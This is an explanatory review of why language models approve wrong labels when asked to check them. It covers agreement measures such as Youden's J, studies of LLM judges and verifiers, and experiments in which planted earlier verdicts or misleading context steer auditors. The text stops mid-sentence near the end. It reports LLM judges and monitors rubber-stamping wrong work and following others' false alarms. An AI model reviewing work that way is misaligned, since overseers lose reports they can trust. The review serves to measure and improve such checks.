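# Why language models confirm existing labels when asked to check them, and whether adversarial auditor prompts help

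## What does it mean for a model to check a label, and how is agreement measured?

A label is a category or verdict that someone has attached to an item of data, such as "spam" on an email, "positive" on a film review, or "mufflers" on a product in an online shop. Developers train machine-learning models on labelled items and score finished models against other labelled items, so wrong labels spoil both the training and the scores. Rechecking every label by hand is slow, so many teams ask a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that answers written requests, whether the labels are right. But the LLM often approves labels that are wrong.

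A sentence from a film review is an example of the kind of item a model might check: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning* (2023) shows it with the label POS, for positive. The label is deliberately wrong because the paper uses it as an example of a bad answer.

### Relabelling, verifying and judging

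In blind relabelling, a model reads this sentence alone and chooses between positive and negative, and someone then compares its choice with the existing label. In label verification, the model reads the sentence together with the label POS and says whether POS is right. The prompts (the texts that the model receives) differ by little more than one word, but the verification prompt already contains an answer. To expose the error, a verifying model has to contradict that answer, whereas a blind model only has to read the sentence properly.

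Judging another model's output is a less constrained task than checking a label. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gave LLMs a school student's faulty Python program and another LLM's feedback on it, and asked them to mark each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid". As in label verification, the judge accepts or rejects existing work, and much of the evidence on over-approval comes from studies of this kind. But a faulty program allows any number of correct comments, whereas a review sentence has only two possible labels, so a judge cannot just write its own feedback and see whether the two match.

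*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) uses both ways of checking. Its datasets pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, which serve as the labels. In one pipeline, the LLM reads a sentence with its existing formula and answers yes, no or "?", using "?" when it is uncertain or the sentence is ambiguous. The other pipeline discards the existing formula because an unreliable one may mislead the model that checks it. The LLM writes a new formula from the sentence and a list of permitted symbols, then checks its own formula in the same way.

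People who check machine-made labels face the same choice. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to label public comments on US federal regulations. In one check, an annotator saw each item with the model's label and judged whether it was right, confirming 97 of the 102 items that the annotator could decide. The paper calls this verification, not blind re-annotation. For a different label, which records whether a final rule took over wording from a comment, the team hid the model's answer and mixed in cases with other answers, and the annotator confirmed 80%. Because the two figures concern different labels, the gap between them does not measure the effect of hiding the model's answer, but a reader who saw only "97 of 102" would want to know which procedure produced it. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers each checked 60 LLM-written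 labels and confirmed all of them. The paper reports this as unanimous confirmation, not independent agreement.

Checking labels is attractive partly because it is faster than assigning them from scratch. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected an LLM's emotion labels on 40 text fragments and later assigned labels without seeing the model's. Agreement was only slightly lower when they worked without the model's labels, but the work took about 50% longer.

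### Where teams use such checks

One use of label checking is dataset cleaning. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) had a group of LLMs relabel four datasets without seeing the original labels, and flagged items where the group was confident of a different label. One item, originally labeled inconsistent, paired a text describing Hillary Clinton as the 2016 Democratic nominee with the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016". After experts reviewed the disagreements, the share of wrong labels came to between 6% and 21%, depending on the dataset. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) used verification for a similar purpose at Google, with LLMs that read a product title and its existing shop category and vote on whether the category is an error.

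Benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models, need the same care. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) points out that their labels stay frozen after release and that later benchmarks reuse them, errors included. Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in about 42% of the entries they inspected in each of two logic benchmarks, and the measured accuracy of three LLMs was 11 to 23 percentage points higher on the corrected versions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an audit of 50 complex tasks by five models costs under $15, though experts still have to review the findings.

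LLMs also review annotations that other LLMs have just made. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), one model labeled what tutors do in online mathematics lessons (give praise, give a hint, correct an error). The same model or another one then checked the label against the codebook and kept or revised it. When a different model checked the label, it also read the first model's reasons.

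### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

An existing label is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either approves it or flags it. So a check can end in a caught error, a missed error, a false flag or a correct approval.

- The **error-detection rate** is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer flags.
- The **false-rejection rate** is the share of correct labels that the reviewer flags.
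- **Informedness**, or J, is the error-detection rate minus the false-rejection rate.
- **Flag precision** is the share of flagged labels that really are wrong.

Jain and colleagues use the term "agreeableness bias" for a reviewer that approves nearly all correct work but fails to reject most wrong work.

J is 0 when a reviewer flags wrong and right labels at the same rate. That rate is 0 for a reviewer that approves everything, 100% for one that flags everything, and about 30% for one that flags 30% of labels at random. A J of 1 means that the reviewer flags every wrong label and no right ones, and a negative J means that it does worse than chance. W. J. Youden proposed the statistic in 1950 for diagnostic tests. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, explains it in betting terms, as the edge a gambler has over someone who guesses.

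Every reviewer has a rejection threshold, the amount of evidence against a label that it needs before flagging it. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches more errors but also raises more false flags, which looks like better checking if you measure only the error-detection rate. Because J subtracts the false-rejection rate, it rises only if detection grows by more than false rejection does.

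### An illustration with 1,000 labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels and 80 are wrong. An LLM reviewer detects 25% of the wrong labels and rejects 4% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, but the two rates are close to those Jain and colleagues measured for typical LLM judges of code feedback.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Correct labels | about 37 | about 883 | 920 |
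| All labels | about 57 | about 943 | 1,000 |

J is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Flag precision is 20 out of 57, or about 35%, so a person who checks the flagged labels will find nothing wrong with roughly two in three. Approval is also weak evidence that a label is correct, since 6.4% of the approved labels are wrong, compared with 8% of all labels before the review.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is still about 90%, but a reviewer that approved every label without reading it would score 92%. This is because accuracy averages performance on wrong labels and performance on correct labels, weighted by the number of each, and here there are 11.5 times as many correct labels as wrong ones.

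Raw agreement with the existing labels is an even worse measure of how well a reviewer checks them. The reviewer in the illustration agrees with 94% of the labels, while a perfect reviewer would agree with 92% and one that approved every label without reading anything would agree with 100%. An LLM judge with the same fault inflates the score of the model it grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that a judge that calls every answer correct reports a score of 100%, however many are wrong.

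How good or bad these figures make a reviewer look depends on how common errors are. The table shows the same reviewer, with the same 25% and 4%, on three datasets. It includes Cohen's kappa (κ), a popular measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Here, kappa compares the reviewer's verdicts with the truth.

| Labels that are wrong | Flag precision | Accuracy | Accuracy if it approved everything | κ | J |
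|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 95.3% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 8% | 35% | 90.3% | 92% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 86% | 60.5% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Only J stays the same when the share of wrong labels changes. This affects how to read published results, because researchers often test reviewers on sets in which half the labels are wrong. A study by You and Paul used 500 wrong and 500 correct labels from a dataset in which about 15% are wrong. Its single-LLM baseline had a flag precision of 66% on the balanced set. If the baseline's rates of flagging wrong labels and correct labels stayed the same, its precision at the dataset's own error level would be about 25%.

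*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case similar to the illustration, though its judges look for safety violations in model responses rather than check labels. Of 1,000 responses, 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false flags; judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), but judge B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%). A judge that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

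Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is better, and it is for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. The difference in flag rates between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.21, a dataset whose error rate is ten percentage points higher than another's would have a flag rate only 2.1 points higher. A team that pays people to look into every flag might still prefer judge B, since judge A catches 16 more errors but also raises 64 more false flags. J measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong from right, but it doesn't account for how much a missed error or a false flag matters to the team.

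Agreement can mislead even when it is corrected for chance. Collot and colleagues warn that κ can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for a judge that handles that class well. High agreement does not make a judge safe to use either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often a statistical test on a judge's scores reports a difference that does not exist. For most agreement measures on rating-scale data, this risk was highest when agreement was high, and it returned to its normal level only when agreement was above 0.99. In studies of verification, Ahtisham and colleagues report how much κ rises after a second pass revises the labels, but that single number does not show how many errors the pass fixed and how many correct labels it made wrong.

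### "Positive" can mean right or wrong

Studies of LLM reviewers use the vocabulary of medical tests but define "positive" differently. Powers observes that the choice of which class to call positive is mathematically arbitrary. A "false positive" can therefore be a missed error in one paper and a correct label flagged as wrong in another.

| Study | A "positive" is | Error-detection rate appears as | False-rejection rate appears as |
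|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | a valid output | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | a correct answer | specificity | 1 − sensitivity |
| You and Paul | a wrong label | recall | not given directly |
| Collot and colleagues | a violation | recall or sensitivity | 1 − specificity |

Some measures are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how many labels are wrong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong response. The reviewer in the illustration has a leniency of 62%, or 60 out of 97 mistakes. With no change in its behaviour, the same reviewer would have a leniency of 16% on a dataset with 1% errors and 95% on one with 50% errors.

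### Who decides that a label is wrong?

To compute an error-detection rate, someone has to know whether the approved labels are correct, as well as the flagged ones. This takes a lot of work: Jain and colleagues spent about 200 person-hours on the feedback of five models. Checking only the flags takes less work, but it measures only flag precision, the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a cybersecurity audit, flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. A verifier then compared about 1,000 flagged questions with reference sources and found the official answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. The paper warns against reading 23.8% as the benchmark's error rate, and the number of errors among the unflagged questions remains unknown.

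Nahum and colleagues sent every disagreement between the LLMs and the original labels to experts, but they counted the original label as correct wherever the two agreed, so they could not detect errors that the LLMs shared with the original annotators. The reference labels of Ahtisham and colleagues have the same gap. They counted a label as true if one human coder and Google's Gemini model agreed on it, and an outside reviewer, who did not know which label came from whom, settled the 501 disagreements. This gap is a problem for a study of over-approval because a model is most likely to approve a wrong label when it makes the same error as the annotator.

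Human annotators who provide the reference labels can also lean towards a verdict they have seen. In *RITE* (2026), which tests how shopping agents cope with faulty tools, annotators committed to their own verdicts on 100 runs before seeing the automatic ones. They then reviewed the runs again with the automatic verdicts and reasons in view. *RITE* uses only the blind round as its main validation, because the reasons may have influenced the annotators' answers in the second round.

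## How strong is the tendency to confirm?

Jain and colleagues measured agreeableness bias on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on every program, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. Human experts labelled the 5,973 feedback items from six of these models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of the invalid items, 362 gave the student wrong advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

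Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback and flagged less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates has an informedness (J) of 0.21, which is better than chance, but it still approves three-quarters of the invalid feedback. AICET, the research group, attributes both rates to all 14 models on its web page *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, but Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 53.5% of the invalid feedback and approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

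Jain and colleagues' description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a strong model that struggles as a judge seems a little harsh. Its J was 0.37, so it told valid from invalid feedback better than the typical judge did, and wasn't merely stricter. But when errors are rare, a stricter judge raises many more false flags. If its rates held for all 5,973 items, Gemini would raise about 1,140 flags, and 21% of them would be correct. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would raise about 330, and 34% would be correct.

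The bias has little effect on the overall scores that judges give, so a plausible score is no evidence that a judge catches errors. If 92.8% of a model's feedback is valid, as it was for two of the six models, a judge that approves 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback would report 94.5%. That is less than two points too high, because the valid items it wrongly rejects offset some of the invalid ones it wrongly approves. The largest error in the study was an underestimate, in which one judge put the valid share for Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the experts had found 92.8%.

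All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid items according to the paper's text, or 29% according to a figure caption, which is between 118 and 131 items. The judges unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid items but unanimously approved 58% of the valid ones. If each judge missed 80% of errors independently, all 14 would miss a given error only about 4% of the time, so some errors seem to be hard for every model. This limits what voting among judges can achieve, which is one reason Jain and colleagues also tried a statistical correction.

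Stronger models were not reliably better at judging answers. Some models that rank high on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, had low error-detection rates.

A detection rate below 25% may be too pessimistic for simple labels. To find fault with a comment on a student's code, a judge has to understand the assignment, the program, the test results and the proposed correction. Checking whether "positive" fits a sentence from a film review takes much less work.

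### What the prompt explains

Jain and colleagues told the judges that the feedback could be wrong. The heading above the feedback says it "may be invalid", and the instructions ask for a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" on every line. The judge also has to list the student's mistakes before looking at the feedback, and to write a short analysis before each verdict. This mild warning and request for reasoning did not prevent over-approval. Whether they reduced it is unknown, because the study has no comparison without them.

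Other parts of the prompt favour approval. It attributes LLM-written feedback to a teaching assistant. Its instruction to find the changes that the assistant made "to correct those mistakes" presupposes that the corrections work. The paper prints the prompt's worked example in shortened form, and the only verdict visible there is "valid".

Examples in the prompt can change how readily a judge flags something. *UDHRBench* (2026) had LLMs look for human rights violations in model responses. Without examples, the model Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every acceptable response it wrongly flagged. With a few examples, the ratio fell to about five to one. An example that shows only approval could plausibly make a judge less likely to flag, but Jain and colleagues did not test other examples.

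The prompt can't be the whole explanation, however, because all 14 judges received the same one and Gemini 2.5 Pro still flagged more than twice as much of the invalid feedback as most of the others. The 25% is best read as a result for these models with this prompt, and a different wording would probably change it by an unknown amount.

### Missing an error and approving when in doubt

A judge may approve a wrong answer because it can't see the error, or because it is unsure and approves anyway. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure of knowledge or reasoning a "judgment error". It reserves "judgment bias" for verdicts that change with something irrelevant, such as length or a confident tone, while the quality of the answer stays the same. By that definition, a low error-detection rate alone doesn't show that a judge is biased.

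An earlier model of leniency helps to separate ability from the habit of saying yes. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked LLMs to grade other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges could see a list of accepted answers, and the task was clear enough for human graders to agree with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The model describes each judge with two numbers:

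- **P_c** is the probability that the judge gives the right verdict because it can tell whether the answer is correct.
- **P_+** is the probability that it says "correct" in all other cases, whatever the truth is. Thakur and colleagues call this the leniency bias.

A judge that guessed evenly when in doubt would have a P_+ of 0.5. The two numbers determine the rates used in label checking:

- error-detection rate = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+)
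- false-rejection rate = (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves P_c. In this model, P_c therefore equals J, and P_+ describes only which way the judge leans when it can't tell.

Thakur and colleagues published P_c and P_+ for eight judges. Seven had a P_+ between 0.69 and 0.99. The eighth, JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, had a P_+ of 0.19. Llama-2 70B had a P_+ of 0.99 but nearly the same P_c as JudgeLM-7B (0.66 and 0.68), so the two are about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The formulas give JudgeLM-7B an error-detection rate of 94% and a false-rejection rate of 26%, while Llama-2 70B detects 66% of errors and rejects almost no correct answers. JudgeLM-7B would therefore look far better to anyone who compared only error detection.

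Leniency matters little when the judge is rarely in doubt. Llama-3 70B had a P_+ of 0.90, but its P_c was 0.87, so it caught about 88% of wrong answers. The typical judge in the code-feedback study has a similar P_+, about 0.95, but catches 25%. Most of that difference comes from ability, probably in large part because Llama-3 70B had a list of accepted answers, which someone verifying a label usually lacks.

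How often a model rejects a wrong answer also depends on the kind of error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". Models may have similar difficulty rejecting a label that is nearly right, like a neighbouring category in a long list.

### Newer models

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent equivalent of label verification. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then checked one another's answers. The checking model was given the question, all the options and the other model's choice, and classified that choice as correct or incorrect. This is nearly the same task as checking a label from a fixed list, except that the questions test expert knowledge and the existing answers come from models.

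Across 413,562 verdicts on text questions, most models approved a large share of the correct answers, but several also approved many wrong ones. GPT-5.5 was the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of questions with images, it approved 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so it detected a much higher share of errors than the typical judge of code feedback did.

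High accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a model checks answers. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, but 80.5% of those answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored almost as well.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested memory instead of reasoning. They asked models to confirm or reject stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, using the true value in one query and an altered value in another. They measured "affirmation bias", the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false statements rejected. It was 18 points for GPT-5.4, which accepted 82% of the true statements and rejected 64% of the false ones. On the same questions, it was about zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the tendency to confirm can differ a lot between leading models from the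 same period.

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements. When Davidson and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more of the true statements (90%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%). Its overall performance still improved, with J rising from 0.46 to 0.51, because it gained more on true statements than it lost on false ones. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini changed more, accepting 91% of true statements, up from 71%, and rejecting 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

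The models also had trouble with near misses in a separate test on pop-music charts, where they were less likely to reject a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than to reject a random song from the top ten.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the automatic verifiers that developers use to reward models during training, also concludes that model-based verifiers tend to err towards accepting answers. It cites an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But it adds that not all verifiers do this. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

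The table applies Thakur and colleagues' two formulas to the published rates. For Llama-3 70B, the rates follow from its published P_c and P_+.

| Judge and task | Source | Error-detection rate | False-rejection rate | J | P_+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, code feedback | Jain and colleagues | 25% | 4% | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | Jain and colleagues | 54% | 16% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
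| Llama-3 70B, trivia with accepted answers shown | Thakur and colleagues | 88% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, questions with images | Choi and colleagues | 60% | 16% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 (low effort), facts from memory | Davidson and colleagues | 64% | 18% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low effort), facts from memory | Davidson and colleagues | 83% | 18% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| LLM verifier, mathematics | *Checking the Checkers* | 66% | 16% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
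| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | *Checking the Checkers* | 98% | 39% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The typical judge of code feedback has the lowest J and the highest P_+ in the table. The tasks differ as well as the models, so the better results can't be credited entirely to newer models. Most of the judges in the table still have a P_+ above 0.5, so they approve more often than not when they can't tell.

Judges do much better when the prompt includes evidence against an answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, planted answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it, and gave the judges the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 such errors, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 and the smaller Gemma 4 26B caught 13. But when the prompt also contained a register entry that wrongly listed the old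 standard as in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only one.

Missing evidence is harder to notice than contradictory evidence. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models compared legal claims with the court decision that supposedly supported them, and recognised between 89% and 100% of the supported claims. All seven wrongly accepted claims that did not appear in the decision more often than claims that the decision contradicted. For glm-4.7, the rates were almost 10% and about 1%.

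LLMs had more trouble detecting invented references. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well three models detect fake bibliography entries. The models caught 66% to 73% of the fakes that an LLM had written, while two of them caught 87% to 94% of the fakes made by altering an entry.

### Models that lean the other way

Some models tend to choose a particular category, whether or not anyone has already assigned it. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models (about seven billion parameters each) label tweets without showing them an existing label. The table shows how often each model missed harmful tweets and how often it labeled harmless tweets as harmful.

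| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets called offensive | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 73% | 3% | 32% | 24% |
| Mistral | 31% | 17% | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 53% |

Zephyr avoided the label "offensive", whereas Mistral and Qwen2.5 applied "hate speech" to more than half of the tweets that were not hate speech. A model's errors did not always lean the same way across tasks. Mistral missed more offensive tweets than it falsely flagged, but it falsely flagged more tweets as hate speech than it missed. Kotte suggests that differences in how developers trained the models to behave may explain these patterns, but the study cannot confirm this because the models differ in too many other ways.

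Opposite errors can also cancel out in the overall share of tweets labeled hateful. Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the tweets in the hate-speech set as hateful, exactly the true share, but it missed about a third of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the others.

The models saw no existing labels, so these results don't measure confirmation, but they do show how a test of it could mislead. Suppose a team compares Zephyr's blind labels with existing ones. Zephyr will agree with 73% of the planted errors if they are all offensive tweets labeled "not offensive", which would make it look very prone to confirming labels. It will disagree with 97% of them, and look like an excellent auditor, if they are all harmless tweets labeled "offensive". A fair test needs wrong labels in both directions, with separate results for each.

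Models that judge finished answers also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the opposite. These are counts of errors, not rates, so they depend partly on how many violations the test contained, but all four models judged the same material.

The clearest case of over-rejection comes from *VerifierBench* (2026), which asked 19 models to write programs that test whether an AI agent has completed a task. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted). This was true even of GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, which had the best overall score. A program may reject anything that differs from the solution the model expected when writing it, whereas a model that reads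 an answer has to find a fault before rejecting it. If so, over-approval depends on the form of the check as well as on the model.

### Few studies test existing labels

Few studies measure label verification directly, and those that do often leave out important rates. You and Paul, for example, don't report the false-rejection rate. *LakeHopper* (2026) asked ChatGPT to check the types that another model had assigned to columns of data tables. ChatGPT was roughly twice as accurate when checking an existing type as when choosing one itself.

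*LakeHopper* itself warns against treating its doubled accuracy as a strong argument for verification. A yes-or-no question is easier to get right by chance than a choice from a long list, and a model that always said yes would score well if most types were correct. The paper reports neither the share of correct types nor how reliable ChatGPT's "no" answers were, so the result is compatible with both careful checking and near-automatic approval.

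For current models, the multiple-choice study by Choi and colleagues is probably the best available substitute. It suggests that a strong model can catch more than half of the wrong answers on hard questions, while rejecting about one correct answer in six. But models produced those wrong answers, and human annotators make different mistakes. The study also does not compare the verdicts with the answers the same model would have given without seeing the existing choice.

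## How much of the agreement comes from seeing the earlier verdict?

A model that approves a wrong label may have followed the label, or it may have made the same mistake as whoever assigned it. Hiding the label helps only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to give the same model the same items twice, once with the label and once without it.

### A test on real labels

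*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) compares how GPT-4.1 classified 441 messages with and without seeing an older model's labels. The messages came from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. The older model, Llama-3-8B, had sorted them into three classes (compliant, drifting and prohibited), and human annotators found about half of its labels wrong. On the 222 messages that Llama had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label 65.8% of the time without seeing it and 81.5% of the time with it in the prompt.

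GPT-4.1 would have agreed with about four-fifths of the wrong labels even without seeing them, presumably because it and the model that assigned them misread the same messages in the same way. But seeing the labels roughly halved the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 21.6% to 11.3%.

Seeing the earlier label accounted for more of the agreement when GPT-4.1 was unlikely to make the same error on its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 messages that Llama had labelled correctly, picked one of the two wrong labels at random for each, and presented it as the earlier label. GPT-4.1 chose that label for 11.4% of the messages without seeing it and for 18.7% when shown it. It classified 167 of the messages correctly when it wasn't shown a label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when it was.

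This task differs slightly from label verification because GPT-4.1 was asked to classify the message, and the earlier label appeared among background details such as an attempt number. The study also showed only wrong labels, so it doesn't measure what a team loses by hiding correct ones. In most datasets the large majority of labels are correct, so a small loss on each could outweigh the benefit of finding the errors.

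### Deleting one clause from a report

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of hiding a verdict. The reviewer's task was to trace a fault rather than check a label, but the choice was similar in form. The reviewer picked one answer from a short list, with or without seeing someone else's answer.

The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps: material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, and intake at a distributor and then a retailer. An LLM agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted one fault, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document, in one of the first five steps. Another LLM, the auditor, read the initial documentation and the six reports and had to name the step where the fault entered.

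An agent that noticed a problem reported the type of anomaly, the step where it suspected the fault began, and a description in its own words. For the comparison, Arslan deleted only the clause naming the suspected step. The auditor still saw that the agent had raised an alarm and what it had observed, so any change in the auditor's answers came from not seeing the suspected step.

When GPT-4.1 mini played the agents and Qwen3-30B the auditor, the effect was large in both directions:

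- **Wrong suggestions.** In 5,864 runs, no agent had named the true origin. The auditor found it in 4.1% of them with the clause and in 45.2% without it.
- **Right suggestions.** In 3,988 runs, at least one agent had named the true origin. Deleting the clause lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

Wrong suggestions made the auditor far less accurate than picking one of the five possible steps at random, which would have been right 20% of the time. The auditor named one of the agents' wrong suspects in 94.4% of runs with the clause and in 3.4% without it. Almost all of this agreement came from seeing the suggestion, whereas most of GPT-4.1's agreement with wrong compliance labels didn't come from seeing the labels. This is probably because the agents made an error that the auditor wouldn't have made alone. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 mini blamed the first step in 95%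 of cases, regardless of where the document had gone missing.

When the agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, the same auditor's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 35.4% where the suggestions were wrong and fell from 80.6% to 71.6% where they were right.

Arslan tested two other explanations. The two versions had originally run two days apart, so Arslan repeated the experiment with both shuffled together, and every effect was within 2.3 percentage points of the first estimate. An agent's free description might also name the true origin even when no agent listed it as the suspected step. Leaving out such runs did not change the gain for GPT-4.1 mini's reports but reduced it for Claude Haiku's from 26.7 points to 20.1.

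The descriptions also help to explain the drop. When Claude Haiku's suggestions were right but its descriptions did not name the origin, deleting the clause caused a drop of 25.2 points instead of 9.0. The suggestion helped the auditor most when the rest of the report contained little evidence.

A reviewer with better evidence may therefore lose less accuracy. When the auditor read the supply chain's raw documentation instead of GPT-4.1 mini's reports, it found the origin in 60.3% of the runs with wrong suggestions and 76.7% of those with right ones. Both figures are higher than with either version of the reports. But where Claude Haiku's suggestions were right, the auditor did better with them (80.6%) than with the documentation (69.1%). A model that checks the label on a film review sees the whole sentence, so it is more like the auditor with the documentation.

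### Stronger auditors and a second setting

Arslan repeated the deletion with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, using about 200 runs for each combination of agents and right or wrong suggestions. Another repetition used a software delivery process, in which six vendors' agents took in source code, then built, tested, analysed, scanned for security problems and released it. The table shows the auditor's accuracy when the agents' suggestions were wrong.

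| Setting | Auditor | Agents | With the suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Supply chain | Qwen3-30B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Supply chain | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| Supply chain | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Supply chain | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Supply chain | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
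| Software | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software | Qwen3-30B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

Every auditor did worse when shown wrong suggestions. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted Claude Haiku's wrong suggestions better than the others, but it still did much better without them. More capable models were not always more independent, since GPT-5 recovered less than the much smaller Qwen3-30B without the clause.

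The drop in accuracy from hiding correct suggestions varied much more. For the two stronger auditors, it was 17.5 and 30.0 points with GPT-4.1 mini's reports, but only 1.5 and 4.5 points with Claude Haiku's, neither distinguishable from zero. In the software setting, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with one set of agents and rose by 4.0 with the other, both within the margin of error. Arslan attributes the lack of a measurable drop there to the reports, which contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault without help.

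### Repeating alarms as well as silence

Every run in the main experiment had a fault, and the auditor's prompt said so. In a separate test, Arslan added runs with no fault and used a neutral prompt, which said there might or might not be a fault. In 7,996 fault-free runs where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody.

An auditor that simply repeated the agents' verdicts would have achieved the same perfect record. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini's reports and 62.6% with Claude Haiku's. The auditor claimed a fault in 74.7% of runs where Claude Haiku had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of runs that really had a fault. It dismissed some false alarms, so it was not copying everything, but its verdicts followed the agents' alarms more closely than they followed the facts.

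This pull towards an earlier verdict, known as anchoring, differs from leniency because a negative verdict can make a judge harsher. In another experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, eight models scored 20 fixed texts. The prompt sometimes included a low earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted the texts 22 percentage points less often.

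Security reviews of code show a similar pattern. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) kept the code the same and changed only the text around it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), that text sometimes included an earlier verdict of "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities and their false-alarm rate rose or fell together, while the share of flagged code that was actually vulnerable barely changed. The surrounding text changed how often the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling safe code from vulnerable code.

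### When does hiding the verdict pay?

Hiding a verdict helps when it is wrong and can hurt when it is right, so the overall result depends on how often each happens. Arslan expresses this as a weighted sum:

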